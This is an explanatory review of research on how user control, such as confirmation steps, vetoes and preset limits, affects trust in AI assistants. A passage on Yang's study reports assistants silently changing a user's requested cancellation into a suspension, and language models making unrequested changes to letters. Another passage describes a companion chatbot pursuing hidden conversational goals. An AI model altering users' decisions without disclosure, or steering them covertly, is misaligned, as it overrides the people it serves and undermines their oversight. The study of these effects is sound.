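# User control over AI decisions and trust in conversational systems

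## What trust and control mean in a conversation with an AI system

A conversational system is software that people use by talking or writing to it in ordinary language. The term covers both scripted chatbots on shop websites and assistants that search, write, buy and book on a person's behalf. Experiments, surveys and interviews have produced mixed results on whether people trust a system more when they keep control over its decisions, as designers often hear. Some of the disagreement is only about words, because "trust" and "control" each cover several things that can change independently.

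Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to book a work trip, with a flight to Lisbon on Tuesday, a hotel near the office and a flight home on Wednesday night. One version of the assistant chooses the flights and the room, pays with the company card and sends the itinerary. Another version makes the same choices but shows them to the employee in a confirmation request, a step at which the system waits for the user's approval before it acts. The confirmation request gives the employee more control. Whether the employee then trusts the assistant more is a separate question, and so is whether they would let it book the next trip.

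### Trust and its parts

Trust is a person's belief that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Lee and See (2004) define it similarly in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. However, they call trust an attitude and distinguish it from the more specific beliefs it is based on. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a traveller remembers that a booking assistant found decent fares last time (belief), expects it on the whole to act in their interest (trust, the attitude), decides to let it book (intention), and lets it book (behaviour).

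An older definition comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". That last clause is hard to reconcile with the designers' claim. If trust is a willingness to go without checking, a traveller's approval of every booking doesn't show whether they trust the system. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a failure to take the risk, and would score it in reverse when measuring trust.

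The two definitions have shaped separate literatures. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that researchers who study trust between people usually describe it as a willingness, while those who study automation describe it as an attitude. In *CUI@CHI 2024*, a workshop proposal, Desai, Dubiel and colleagues (2024) found no clear and generally accepted definition of trust for conversational systems. So participants in two experiments that both report an effect on "trust" may have answered questions about different things.

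Mayer and colleagues also identify three grounds on which people find someone trustworthy. Ability, often called competence, is the skill to do a particular job, so an assistant that is good with flights may be bad with visa rules. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the trustor accepts.

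Benevolence is an odd quality to look for in software, so Lee and See ask instead about purpose, meaning why the designers built the system and whether the user knows why. In their scheme, ability becomes performance, and integrity becomes process, the way the system works. The traveller's assistant may be excellent at finding hotels and still favour the chain that pays its maker a commission. A traveller who suspects this rates the assistant high on competence and low on benevolence, but a single question such as "how much do you trust this assistant?" does not separate the two judgements.

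### Reliance, and trust that fits the system

Reliance means acting on what a system says or does, which is different from saying that one trusts it. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. People also weigh their workload, their confidence in their own skill and the effort of handing the task over. A traveller who trusts an assistant may still book a trip by hand because typing out the request would take longer. If the same traveller distrusted the assistant but had only ten minutes before a meeting, they might let it make the booking anyway.

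Mayer and colleagues argue that a person acts on their trust in another party only when it exceeds the risk they see in the situation. A traveller might therefore let an assistant handle a refundable train ticket but personally handle a non-refundable flight to a client, even though their opinion of the assistant hasn't changed. A researcher who looks only at the behaviour could easily mistake a change in the stakes for a change in trust.

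Trust in a system is appropriate when it matches how well the system performs. People tend to misuse a system they trust too much and to leave a useful one unused when they trust it too little. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. People also need to match their trust to how well the system performs each task. Someone who trusts the travel assistant moderately for everything, when it is excellent at fares and poor at visas, will check the fares too often and the visas too rarely.

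### Control that exists and control that people feel

Controllability is the degree to which a person can direct, correct, stop or undo what a system decides. The term is older than modern AI. An international standard on the design of interactive software lists it among seven principles, and Userfocus' *ISO 9241 Part 110* summarises it as the user's ability to control the pace and sequence of the interaction. That definition suits a booking form, which does nothing until the user presses a key, but it does not cover an assistant that acts without waiting for the user, for example by paying for a hotel.

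Objective control consists of the interventions that a system actually allows, whether or not the user notices them. Designers have to build these in. In a standards project, BSI, the British standards body, asks developers of AI systems to consider during design the exact points at which control can pass from the system to a person or another outside agent. Perceived control is the user's sense of being able to influence what the system does. In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, the psychologist Skinner (1996) used this distinction to organize more than 100 terms related to control. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides perceived control into the belief that an outcome can be controlled and the belief that one has the skill to control it. For example, the traveller may know that the booking can be changed but doubt that they would spot a bad fare.

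*Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, a laboratory study of stress, shows that perceived control can differ widely from actual control. Among participants who had no control over the unpleasant stimuli, 47.5% still fell into groups with medium or rising perceived control. Only eight of those who did have control fell into the group with the lowest perceived control, and they had also done worse at the task, so in practice they had controlled little. Their results illustrate that a control that takes skill to operate gives less control to people who lack the skill. The study used unpleasant stimuli in a laboratory, so the size of the gap between perceived and actual control may not carry over to tasks like booking a hotel.

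### Having the final say, and other kinds of control

The confirmation request gives the traveller the final say, since nothing happens without a yes. This is the most obvious kind of control, but it can be surprisingly weak. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, asked 360 people to manage an imaginary $10,000 investment, which they later chose to withdraw. They told an assistant to draft the cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, with no indication of the difference. They could approve and send the letter, request changes or hold it. Forty-five sent a letter that still only suspended the investment. Seven sent a real cancellation, compared with 53 of the 60 people whose assistant did as they asked. The two groups gave their assistants similar ratings on whether it had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind.

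Of the 45, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension, and the other 11 still wanted to cancel. Yang asked only after the letter had gone, so the answers don't establish what they understood when they pressed send. The assistant's replies were also scripted, so the experiment measures what an approval step catches, but not how often real assistants make such a switch. In a separate test with six language models, Yang found unrequested changes in 71 of 197 letters, though most of these softened the message without changing the decision.

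Correcting an error is a different kind of control, and it depends on the user finding the error. In Yang's experiment, participants who said the letter should announce an exit received a proper cancellation, while those who asked only for a change of tone got a tidier letter that was still wrong. Likewise, the traveller who writes "something cheaper, please" may get a cheaper hotel that is still in the wrong part of town.

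Users can also set limits in advance. *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration* (Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva, 2022) illustrates this with a sample dialogue about cinema tickets. The user tells the agent always to take the cheapest seat, to remove any extras and to book the front row only if nothing else is free, and the agent keeps these settings for later bookings. For the work trip, the limits might be a maximum price and no departures before seven. Such rules are useful because they govern decisions the user never sees, but they don't help with cases that nobody foresaw.

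Another question is who takes the initiative. In another of the dialogues by Dubiel and colleagues, a user who wants an Italian restaurant asks for a proactive recommendation. The agent picks one and offers to reserve a table, but the user declines, switches the agent to "manual control" and names a district to search. The user has the final say under both settings, but the switch changes who steers the search. Dubiel and colleagues also describe a study of search software in which people gladly let the system suggest keywords but wanted to add them themselves. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on people making things together with AI, describes the distinction as one between agency, which is about initiating an intention, and control, which is about the means of carrying it out.

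In open-ended conversation, it can be hard to tell who is leading. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) studied 22 adults who chatted for a month with a companion chatbot that had a goal for each conversation, which the researchers revealed only afterwards. The study concludes that the participants and the chatbot jointly established control, turn by turn, as people set boundaries and the chatbot steered the conversation.

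The last kind of control is the power to stop the system or undo what it has done. This depends partly on things outside the software, such as whether the airline will refund a fare. If the fare is refundable, the traveller with the assistant that books at once can cancel the next morning, and may be better placed than a traveller who approved a non-refundable ticket in a hurry.

Researchers often combine these powers into a single scale. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations by a five-level Human Agency Scale, which runs from an AI that handles the task alone to an AI that cannot function without continuous human involvement. The scale is useful for comparing large numbers of conversations, but it would probably assign the same level to two assistants that book alone, even if only one had a strict budget and free cancellation.

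### From wording to actions

For most of their history, conversational systems let people control little except what they typed or said. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, matched keywords in a typed sentence and replied from a script. Voice assistants later matched each spoken request to one of a fixed set of commands. In 2022, Dubiel and colleagues described people using these assistants mainly for the weather, factual questions, music and alarms, and beginning to use them for shopping and takeaway orders.

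Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, removed the need for a script. These models produce only text, but tool calling connects that text to other software. A developer gives the model a list of functions, such as one that searches flights and one that buys a ticket, and the inputs each requires. When the model's output contains a request for one of these functions with the inputs filled in, software around the model runs the function and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Booking the Lisbon trip might take a dozen such calls.

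When the model requests a tool call, the surrounding software can run it, block it, or ask the traveller to confirm and hold the call until they approve. A model's tendency to write "Shall I book this?" can look identical on the screen, but it is a weaker safeguard because nothing stops the model from skipping the question next time.

With a text-only system, a poor hotel suggestion did no harm until the user acted on it. A system that can call tools may have already charged a poor choice to the company card by the time the traveller reads about it. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, draws a broader contrast between older software, which needs a person to start it, and AI systems, which can start actions from cues in a person's behaviour or surroundings and, in some contexts, carry them out independently.

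### The claim as a chain

The advice that designers hear packs several steps into one. Spelled out, it runs:

objective control → perceived control → trust → reliance

The company adds a confirmation request to its travel assistant. Travellers notice it and feel that they can influence the booking. This feeling leads them to trust the assistant, so they use it to book more of their trips.

Any of these links can fail even when the others don't. Travellers may tap "approve" so automatically that the new step doesn't make them feel more in control, or they may feel in charge of an assistant that ignores much of what they tell it. They may feel fully in control but trust the assistant less, because reviewing each draft has shown them how often it picks the wrong hotel. They may also trust the assistant but still book by hand, perhaps because company policy requires it.

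Reliance can also rise with no change in trust. Under the rule that Mayer and colleagues propose, a veto or free cancellation could do this by lowering the risk that the traveller sees. Their model also allows reliance to increase trust. When a risk turns out well, the person's opinion of the other party improves, so a traveller may trust the assistant because they relied on it. A survey that finds trust and use rising together cannot show whether trust led to use or use led to trust.

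Even if control leads users to trust an assistant, and trust leads them to rely on it more, that reliance may not benefit them. If the assistant is bad at its job, users are worse off when a confirmation request leads them to hand over more trips.

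## Theoretical reasons why control could raise or lower trust

Most of the theory behind the claim that control builds trust comes from research on managers and their staff, business partnerships and human motivation. This theory includes four arguments that control should raise trust, or at least reliance, and three that it should lower trust or leave it unchanged. The differences matter because the arguments lead to different predictions. If travellers report more trust when they can veto a booking, three of the four arguments for higher trust could explain the result, and a researcher would need further details to tell which is right.

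### Less to lose

The simplest argument is that control reduces risk. A mistake does less harm if the user can catch it in time or reverse it, and people hand over a task more readily when they have less to lose. So travellers with a veto or free cancellation should give the assistant more bookings than travellers with neither. Das and Teng's *Trust, Control, and Risk in Strategic Alliances* applies the general idea to partnerships between firms, treating trust and control as the two main factors that determine risk. A firm may feel safe sharing its designs because it believes in its partner's good faith, or because the contract lets it inspect the partner's factory.

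Mayer and colleagues' rule implies that reliance should then rise while ratings of competence and benevolence stay about the same. The effect should be largest for expensive, non-refundable trips and close to zero when the airline would refund the fare anyway. Trust might grow later if the extra bookings turn out well.

A confirmation request protects against a mistake only if the user can notice it. A traveller can see the wrong date in a draft flight booking, but not a cheaper fare that the draft leaves out. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether it got the content right. A confirmation request lets the user make that judgement beforehand. This matters when an action is hard to reverse, since an undo button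 helps little once the recipient has read the email.

### Having a say

Another argument comes from research on procedural justice, which is about whether people find a decision process fair, regardless of whether they like the result. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of control a person can have in a dispute. Process control is the chance to present one's case, which later researchers usually call voice, and decision control is power over the verdict. An assistant that asks "Any preferences for the hotel?" offers voice, while one that asks the user to confirm its choice offers decision control.

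The argument is that people who have a say find the procedure fairer, and that people trust those who treat them fairly. *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, 1995) reports an experiment that tested both claims with existing management teams. Members' trust in their leader depended on whether the leader considered their input and on how much influence they had over the decision. Perceived fairness statistically accounted for only part of the effect on trust, so the procedures probably affected trust in some other way too.

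Letting users voice an opinion may raise trust even when it doesn't affect the decision. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students received a target for a piece of work. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late to change the target still judged it fairer than those who could not comment did. If this carries over to software, an assistant could gain some trust just by asking users about their preferences and acknowledging the answer.

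*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a compatible result from a randomized experiment with 181 people. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed these next to the predicted support for each policy. Using the display raised trust and perceived legitimacy, even though every participant encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. The experiment tested the display and did not give participants power to change the decisions, so it is stronger evidence that process matters than that user control does.

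Asking people for their views and then ignoring them could lower trust. Management researchers use the term "pseudo voice" for when a manager asks for opinions with no intention of considering them. Korsgaard and colleagues' result implies that leaders who disregard input earn less trust than leaders who consider it, but this does not show that ignoring input is worse than never asking for it. It could be worse because asking leads people to expect that their views will be considered, and Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996), in *The Consistency Rule and the Voice Effect*, found that people judge a procedure partly by whether it matches what they expected.

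Suppose the assistant asks where the traveller wants to stay, and the traveller types "near the office". Trust should rise if the draft shows a hotel near the office and fall if it shows one by the airport, perhaps below that of a traveller whose assistant never asked. Both effects depend on what the traveller notices, since someone who never looks up the hotel's address may still feel heard.

The effect of having a say may also depend on how much power the authority holds. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, found in two experiments that voice had less influence on how people judged a procedure when their outcomes depended heavily on the authority. Their explanation is that very dependent people assume the authority may not consider their views. Van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer (2010), in *The role of authority power in explaining procedural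 fairness effects*, found that unfair procedures damaged trust more when the authority was powerful. An employee whose company forbids booking any other way is in roughly this position. Offering that employee a box for preferences might do little to raise trust, while an obviously unfair process might damage it badly.

All of this research is about people judging other people. The link to software is an idea called "Computers Are Social Actors", which Li and colleagues describe in their review. It holds that people often apply social norms to machines, usually without realizing it. If so, a traveller could feel slighted by an assistant that ignores a request. But they might instead see a bug and rate the assistant as less competent without considering it unfair. A study would have to ask about competence and fairness separately.

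Being fair to one person can also mean being less fair to another. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes discussions of fairness at Kiva, a nonprofit that lets the public lend small sums to borrowers. The study treats some control over a system's decisions as integral to procedural justice, and autonomy came up repeatedly. But funding more loans gives more borrowers a chance at economic autonomy, so the designers had to ask whose autonomy should come first. A travel assistant raises a smaller version of this problem, because the more freely employees can override its choices, the less control their employer has over the travel budget.

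### Autonomy and respect

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people have basic psychological needs for autonomy (acting willingly, in ways they endorse), competence and relatedness (feeling connected to others). The argument for control is that a system the user can direct meets the need for autonomy, and that people come to trust whatever meets their needs. If that's right, control should raise trust most in tasks people care about, such as choosing a honeymoon hotel, and least in chores.

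It is doubtful that meeting a person's need for autonomy also makes them trust the system. Self-determination theory is mainly about motivation and well-being, and a person can enjoy making choices with a tool they consider unreliable. Autonomy is also different from independence. Deci and Ryan allow that a person can willingly depend on someone else, so a traveller who hands over the planning of a whole trip because they want to is acting autonomously. Being asked to approve ten separate decisions could make that traveller feel more managed than handing over the planning would.

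This suggests that people need a choice about how much control to keep, and that having this choice may matter more than the amount they end up with. A study could test this by letting some travellers choose whether the assistant asks before booking, then assigning the same settings to others. If autonomy is what matters, the travellers who chose should report more trust, even though both groups have the same controls.

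The controls an assistant offers may also affect what users think of the company behind it. Suppose the company lets travellers exclude hotels that pay it a commission. Travellers who notice may conclude that the company respects their interests, since it is giving up money. A button that changes the colour of the chat window is much weaker evidence of this, because any company could afford to add one. So controls that cost the company money should raise ratings of benevolence more than free ones do, even among travellers who never use them, but they shouldn't change ratings of competence.

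The same control can send the opposite signal. A message that reads "Check every detail before approving, as you are responsible for errors" may suggest that the company doubts its own product or wants someone else to blame. How the traveller interprets the message probably depends on its wording and on what they already think of the company.

### Does control replace trust?

The most basic objection follows from Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. A traveller who approves every booking is never vulnerable to the assistant's decisions, so never needs to trust it. Control would then be a substitute for trust. A company could test this by removing the veto. Travellers who had relied on it should return to booking by hand, while those who had learned to do without it should keep using the assistant.

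Some studies could find substitution just because of how they measure trust. Li and colleagues list reduced oversight and more delegation among the behaviours that researchers treat as signs of trust. An employee who checks every draft because company policy requires it will score as distrustful on such a measure.

Researchers who study alliances between firms have argued about this for decades. Das and Teng (1998), in *Between trust and control*, argue that a firm's confidence in its partner's cooperation has two separate sources, trust and control, which add to each other and are not opposites. Control mechanisms also affect how much the firm trusts its partner, and the level of trust affects how much control those mechanisms deliver. In the case of the traveller's veto, a traveller who thinks the assistant's summary is honest can use it to decide, but one who suspects that it leaves things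 out gets less control from the same veto.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, avoid the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Strict trust is trust in the other party's own willingness and competence, while global trust covers everything a person needs in order to rely on that party's action. They argue that control works against strict trust but complements it in producing global trust. For example, a traveller may doubt that the assistant would choose well alone but still be comfortable relying on it if they can veto its choices.

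They add that control itself requires some trust, since the traveller has to believe that the "cancel" button works. Control can also increase even strict trust by making the other party more willing or more effective. For example, a builder may work more carefully because the client inspects the site. With an assistant, the nearest equivalent to the builder may be the company, which could learn from travellers' vetoes and fix the faults they reveal.

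Castelfranchi and Falcone conclude that control can either raise or lower trust, depending on the circumstances. That is probably true, but a theory that allows both results is hard to prove wrong. Researchers could test it by asking users of a travel-booking assistant two questions: "Would this assistant book well if you left it alone?" and "Would you be comfortable booking your next trip this way?" Giving users a veto could lower their ratings on the first question and raise them on the second, so a study that measured only "trust" might find no effect.

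They also distinguish control that prevents mistakes, such as a price limit, from control that limits the damage afterwards, such as free cancellation. The distinction matters for the substitution test because a traveller with free cancellation still sees what the assistant does when nobody stops it, and so has a chance to learn whether it deserves trust. A traveller who edits every draft may not get that chance.

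In *The Trust/Control Duality*, Möllering (2005) objects to treating trust and control as separate quantities. In Möllering's account, both are ways of forming positive expectations of a party that could do harm. These expectations are control when they rest on the rules and structures around that party, and trust when they rest on its goodwill. Rules never remove all of the party's freedom, so control always leaves some need for trust. Trust in turn depends on shared rules about what counts as goodwill.

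Möllering uses the example of a 1999 book negotiation between the publisher Heiner Lindner and Oskar Lafontaine, who had just resigned as Germany's finance minister. Lindner's safeguards were written offers, draft contracts and a rule of the trade that bidding ends once the author has chosen a publisher. Lafontaine chose Lindner's firm but, according to Lindner's published diary, then double-crossed him. Lafontaine rejected the accusation. If the diary is right, the rule protected Lindner only as long as Lafontaine meant to keep it.

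Möllering's argument also applies to software controls, with the company in Lafontaine's place. Software can be stricter than a rule of the publishing trade, since a company can block every payment above 400 euros, whatever the assistant tries to do, and this leaves the assistant no freedom to exploit. But the traveller still has to trust the people who built the block and could remove it. A scandal about the company should therefore make its controls less reassuring, even if they work exactly as before.

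None of these three works tests the idea on software, and Möllering presents the book deal only as an illustration. Still, an experiment could test the competing views. Researchers could give some travellers reasons to trust the assistant and others reasons to doubt it, then give half of each group a veto. If control substitutes for trust, the veto should increase reliance most among the doubters. If control needs trust to work, the veto should increase reliance most among those who already trust the assistant or its maker. If the effects of control and trust add up, the veto should increase reliance about equally in both groups.

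### Effort, blame and memory

Control takes work because each confirmation request makes the traveller stop, read and decide, and saving work is presumably a large part of the assistant's appeal. As requests pile up, people are likely to use the assistant less or start approving without reading, which removes the effort along with most of their real control. This argument is mainly about reliance, but trust could also suffer if the traveller starts to wonder why a capable assistant needs permission to book a four-euro bus ticket.

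Control also brings responsibility. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who turn to generative AI for emotional support, 21 participants described being in control of their conversations. Many took this to mean that users are mainly responsible when things go wrong. One participant argued that nobody forces people to use the AI or follow what it tells them. However, most participants thought they were being asked about users in general, and the study notes that they might answer differently about harm to themselves.

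Responsibility for a decision could make people less willing to rely on an assistant, but also less likely to lose trust in it when the decision turns out badly. An employee who will have to explain an expensive hotel to their manager may prefer to choose it by hand. After a bad booking, a traveller who pressed "approve" may blame themselves, and so lose less trust in the assistant than someone whose assistant booked alone. This could harm the traveller, who may keep trusting an assistant that has just shown a weakness.

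Finally, control could lower trust by making an assistant's mistakes easier to remember. Someone who corrects a draft has to find the error, think about it and type a replacement. Slamecka and Graf (1978) showed that people remember words they have produced themselves better than words they have only read. If something similar holds for corrections, people who correct an assistant will remember its mistakes especially well and overestimate how many it makes. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of trust, and the effect should appear in those estimates.

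A lower estimate wouldn't show that memory was the cause, though, because people who correct drafts may see errors that other users miss, in which case their lower trust is more accurate. To isolate the effect of memory, a study could show all participants the same errors and have only half the participants correct them. *Assistant or Actor?* cites earlier work in which people formed expectations of a multi-purpose AI system and revised them cautiously as they moved between tasks. Three corrections on the first trip may therefore lower trust more than three on the tenth.

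### Control that people only feel

The arguments so far mostly assume that people who feel in control have some control. The psychologist Ellen Langer questioned this in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), which describes people expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify. In one experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets that all had the same chance of winning. Some chose their ticket and others took the one they were given. When Langer's team later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

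Langer argued that people fall into the illusion of control when a game of chance looks like a game of skill, for example because it involves choice, familiarity or active participation. Conversations with an AI system have all of these features, since the user picks the words, watches the answer change and gets better with practice. Users could easily overestimate how much of the result comes from their prompts. If feeling in control is enough to raise trust, a "comfort" slider that has no effect on the hotel search should raise trust as much as a real one, at least until the traveller discovers that the system ignores it.

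*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) seriously challenges Langer's explanation. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people think a good result was more likely, unless the choice really did improve their chances. In the exceptions, some people already believed that identical options were different. The office workers may have asked for more money because they liked the ticket they had picked or feared regretting the sale, rather than because they thought the ticket was more likely to win.

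So a choice with no effect may make travellers happier or feel more involved without making them expect a better hotel. Those feelings would be a much weaker basis for trust. People may still misjudge their control, since the stress experiment described earlier found a wide gap between felt and actual control. But to test the illusion, researchers should ask travellers how good they expect the booking to be, as well as how much control they feel.

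### What each mechanism predicts for the travel assistant

Besides these effects, the quality of the bookings can influence trust. According to *Assistant or Actor?*, a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that features of the system, such as its reliability, predicted trust better than features of the user or the surroundings. A veto could therefore raise trust simply by leading to better hotels. To exclude this possibility, the predictions below assume that the company adds a control without changing how well the assistant works.

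| Mechanism | When it should matter most | Trust the traveller reports | What the traveller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller possible loss | Expensive, non-refundable trips with errors the traveller can spot | Little change at first | Hands over more bookings |
| Being heard | The assistant asks for preferences | Rises if the draft reflects them, falls if it visibly ignores them | Gives fuller preferences, or stops giving them after being ignored |
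| Need for autonomy | Trips the traveller cares about, with a free choice of settings | Rises with the sense of acting willingly | Keeps control of some trips and delegates others |
| Signal of respect | The control costs the company something | Benevolence rises, competence stays the same | Uses the assistant more, even without using the control |
| Control in place of trust | The company later removes the control | No growth in the belief that the assistant would do well alone | Returns to booking by hand |
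| Effort and responsibility | Many small approvals, or a traveller who must answer for the result | Falls less after a bad booking that the traveller approved | Books by hand, or approves without reading |
| Memorable errors | Drafts that the traveller has to correct | Competence falls further than it would from seeing the same errors | Hands over fewer bookings |
| Illusion of control | Choices that have no effect on the booking | Rises until the traveller discovers this | Relies on the assistant more than the real control justifies |

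## How studies vary and measure user control

The predictions above assume that a company adds one control to its assistant and changes nothing else. Experimenters rarely manage to change only one thing, and they also have to measure control and trust with statements that participants can rate in a few minutes.

### What experimenters change

Studies often compare people who can only accept or reject a suggestion with people who can correct it. With a travel assistant, for example, one group might accept or refuse the proposed hotel, while the other could replace it with another. *Trust and Perceived Control in Burnout Support Chatbots* (Degachi, Al Owayyed and Tielman, 2023) made this comparison with a chatbot that suggested three therapeutic goals to students and recent graduates. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt,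 Nourani and Ragan, 2020) used software that appeared to find faces in photographs and draw boxes around them. All 153 participants judged whether the boxes were right, but only some could delete wrong boxes and draw new ones.

Other experiments compare an assistant that asks before it acts with one that acts at once, like the two assistants in the Lisbon example. In *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026), more than 450 employed people in Germany asked a chatbot to file a business trip request. One version filed the request as soon as it had the details, while the other listed the details and waited for approval. Software outside the model held the request back until the model called a second function to confirm that the user had agreed, so the safeguard still depended on the model interpreting the user's answer correctly.

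Adjustable settings give people control before a decision comes up, as when the traveller sets a maximum price. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025), a survey of 60 papers, mentions preference profiles that users can edit. But the survey finds that customization often stops at surface features such as tone, and that few studies of tools for creating things with AI examine whether users can override the model's assumptions. A traveller who can make the assistant friendlier but can't stop it from assuming that the cheapest hotel is the best has little control over the trip.

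Experimenters can also vary who takes the initiative. The travel assistant could suggest a hotel first, or wait for the traveller to name a district. In *Effects of Timing on Users’ Agency during Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2017), Yu and Blackwell studied a much simpler task, in which 22 people watched shapes appear on a screen and then recalled which had appeared where. Sometimes the computer set the pace, regularly or irregularly, and sometimes the person did. In a third arrangement, the person first clicked through a row of crosses, and the computer then showed the shapes at the same rhythm. The pauses lasted 0.3 to 2 seconds, and Yu and Blackwell say they have no evidence yet about longer ones, such as those in a conversation about hotels.

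People can take part in the planning of a long task, its execution or both. Belosevic's survey includes systems in which the model writes a plan before carrying it out. If such a system were booking a trip, a traveller could edit the plan, perhaps moving the outbound flight to the evening before, or supervise the execution by approving each purchase. A traveller who only edits the plan won't see the assistant pick the wrong date at the checkout, and one who only approves purchases may not learn that the plan left out a cheaper route. An experiment needs four groups to separate the effects of the two kinds of control: planning only, execution only, both and neither.

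An experimenter can also keep the software the same and change only what people are told about it. For example, half the users of a travel assistant might read that an employee of the travel company makes the final decision on each booking, and the other half that the assistant does. Both groups can do the same things, so the experiment doesn't test user control, and any difference in trust comes from their beliefs about who decides.

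Honeycutt and colleagues gave some participants real control over the current photograph but only the appearance of control over later ones. These participants could correct the boxes on each photograph. The researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated, but had prepared every box in advance.

### What participants rate

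Most of these studies measure control and trust with Likert scales. Participants rate how much they agree with each statement, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers average the ratings for related statements. Yu and Blackwell instead used pairs of opposite statements, with a slider between them.

Degachi and colleagues adapted Yu's pairs for their chatbot, which they called M. They measured trust with the Human-Computer Trust Scale from Gulati, Sousa and Lamas (2019), *Design, development and evaluation of a human-computer trust scale*. The sample statements below from that scale follow the revised nine-item version in Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), *How Much Trust is Enough?*. Honeycutt and colleagues took three statements from a questionnaire Madsen and Gregor published in 2000.

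| Questionnaire | Intended to measure | Sample statements | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu's scale, as Degachi and colleagues reworded it | Perceived control | "M adapted to me" against "I adapted to M"; "M intended to help me" against "M intended to complete its own task" | Seven points between the opposites |
| Six autonomy items in Hennekeuser and colleagues | Perceived autonomy | "I could control how the tasks were done"; "I felt like I could decide how to complete the tasks" | Five points |
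| Four trust items in Hennekeuser and colleagues | Trust | "I trust this chatbot"; "I believe this chatbot will not act in a way that harms me" | Seven points |
| Human-Computer Trust Scale of Gulati and colleagues | Trust | The system "will act in my best interest"; "It is risky to interact with" the system | Five points |
| Madsen and Gregor items in Honeycutt and colleagues | Trust | "The system performs reliably"; "It is easy to follow what the system does" | Seven points |

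Researchers usually check a set of statements with Cronbach's alpha, a number that shows how closely the answers rise and fall together. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and many researchers accept anything above 0.7. For *k* statements whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, a common version of the formula is:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A longer questionnaire can have a higher Cronbach's alpha even if its statements are no more closely related. Six statements with an average correlation of 0.68 give an alpha of 0.93, the value Hennekeuser and colleagues report for their autonomy items. Two statements with the same correlation give only 0.81.

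A high alpha means that the answers are consistent, but this may be because the statements repeat each other. Hennekeuser and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for values above 0.90. For example, one of their autonomy statements is about deciding how to complete the tasks, and another is about having the flexibility to decide this. Statements can also have a good alpha without measuring a single thing. The revised Human-Computer Trust Scale covers competence, benevolence, risk and the protection that laws and regulations give, yet its alpha was 0.81 and 0.86 in the two studies by Beltrão and colleagues.

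### Statements that miss their target

All six of Hennekeuser and colleagues' autonomy items are about how participants did "the tasks", and none mentions the chatbot. But the researchers had fixed the task by having everyone play Anna Schneider, an employee who had to travel from Hamburg to Munich on 30 September 2025. A participant could reasonably report having little freedom, whichever version of the chatbot they used. An item such as "I could have stopped the chatbot from filing the wrong trip" would test more directly what a confirmation request adds.

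Yu and Blackwell analysed the five pairs in Yu's scale separately and called only one of them "sense of control". That pair was about who controlled the pace. Degachi and colleagues changed it to one about who controlled M's understanding of the user, then combined all five pairs into a score for perceived control. One of the other pairs is about feeling relaxed and another is about feeling confident, so a student who feels tense because the conversation is about burnout would score as having less control.

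The pair about whether M intended to help closely resembles a benevolence statement in the Human-Computer Trust Scale, that the system will do its best to help. Degachi and colleagues found that perceived control was more clearly associated with benevolence than with competence. Some of that link may exist only because both questionnaires contain nearly the same statement.

Trust items can also measure competence. The three that Honeycutt and colleagues used cover the system's reliability, whether a highly competent person could do as well, and how easy the system is to follow. These items suit software that finds faces, since users have little reason to wonder whose interests it serves, but they would miss a traveller's suspicion that an assistant favours hotels that pay commission. Madsen and Gregor's full questionnaire also covers faith in the system and personal attachment to it, and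 Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the questionnaire, calls the emotional parts the strongest indicators of trust. The guide adds that nobody had yet reported a full validation of the questionnaire.

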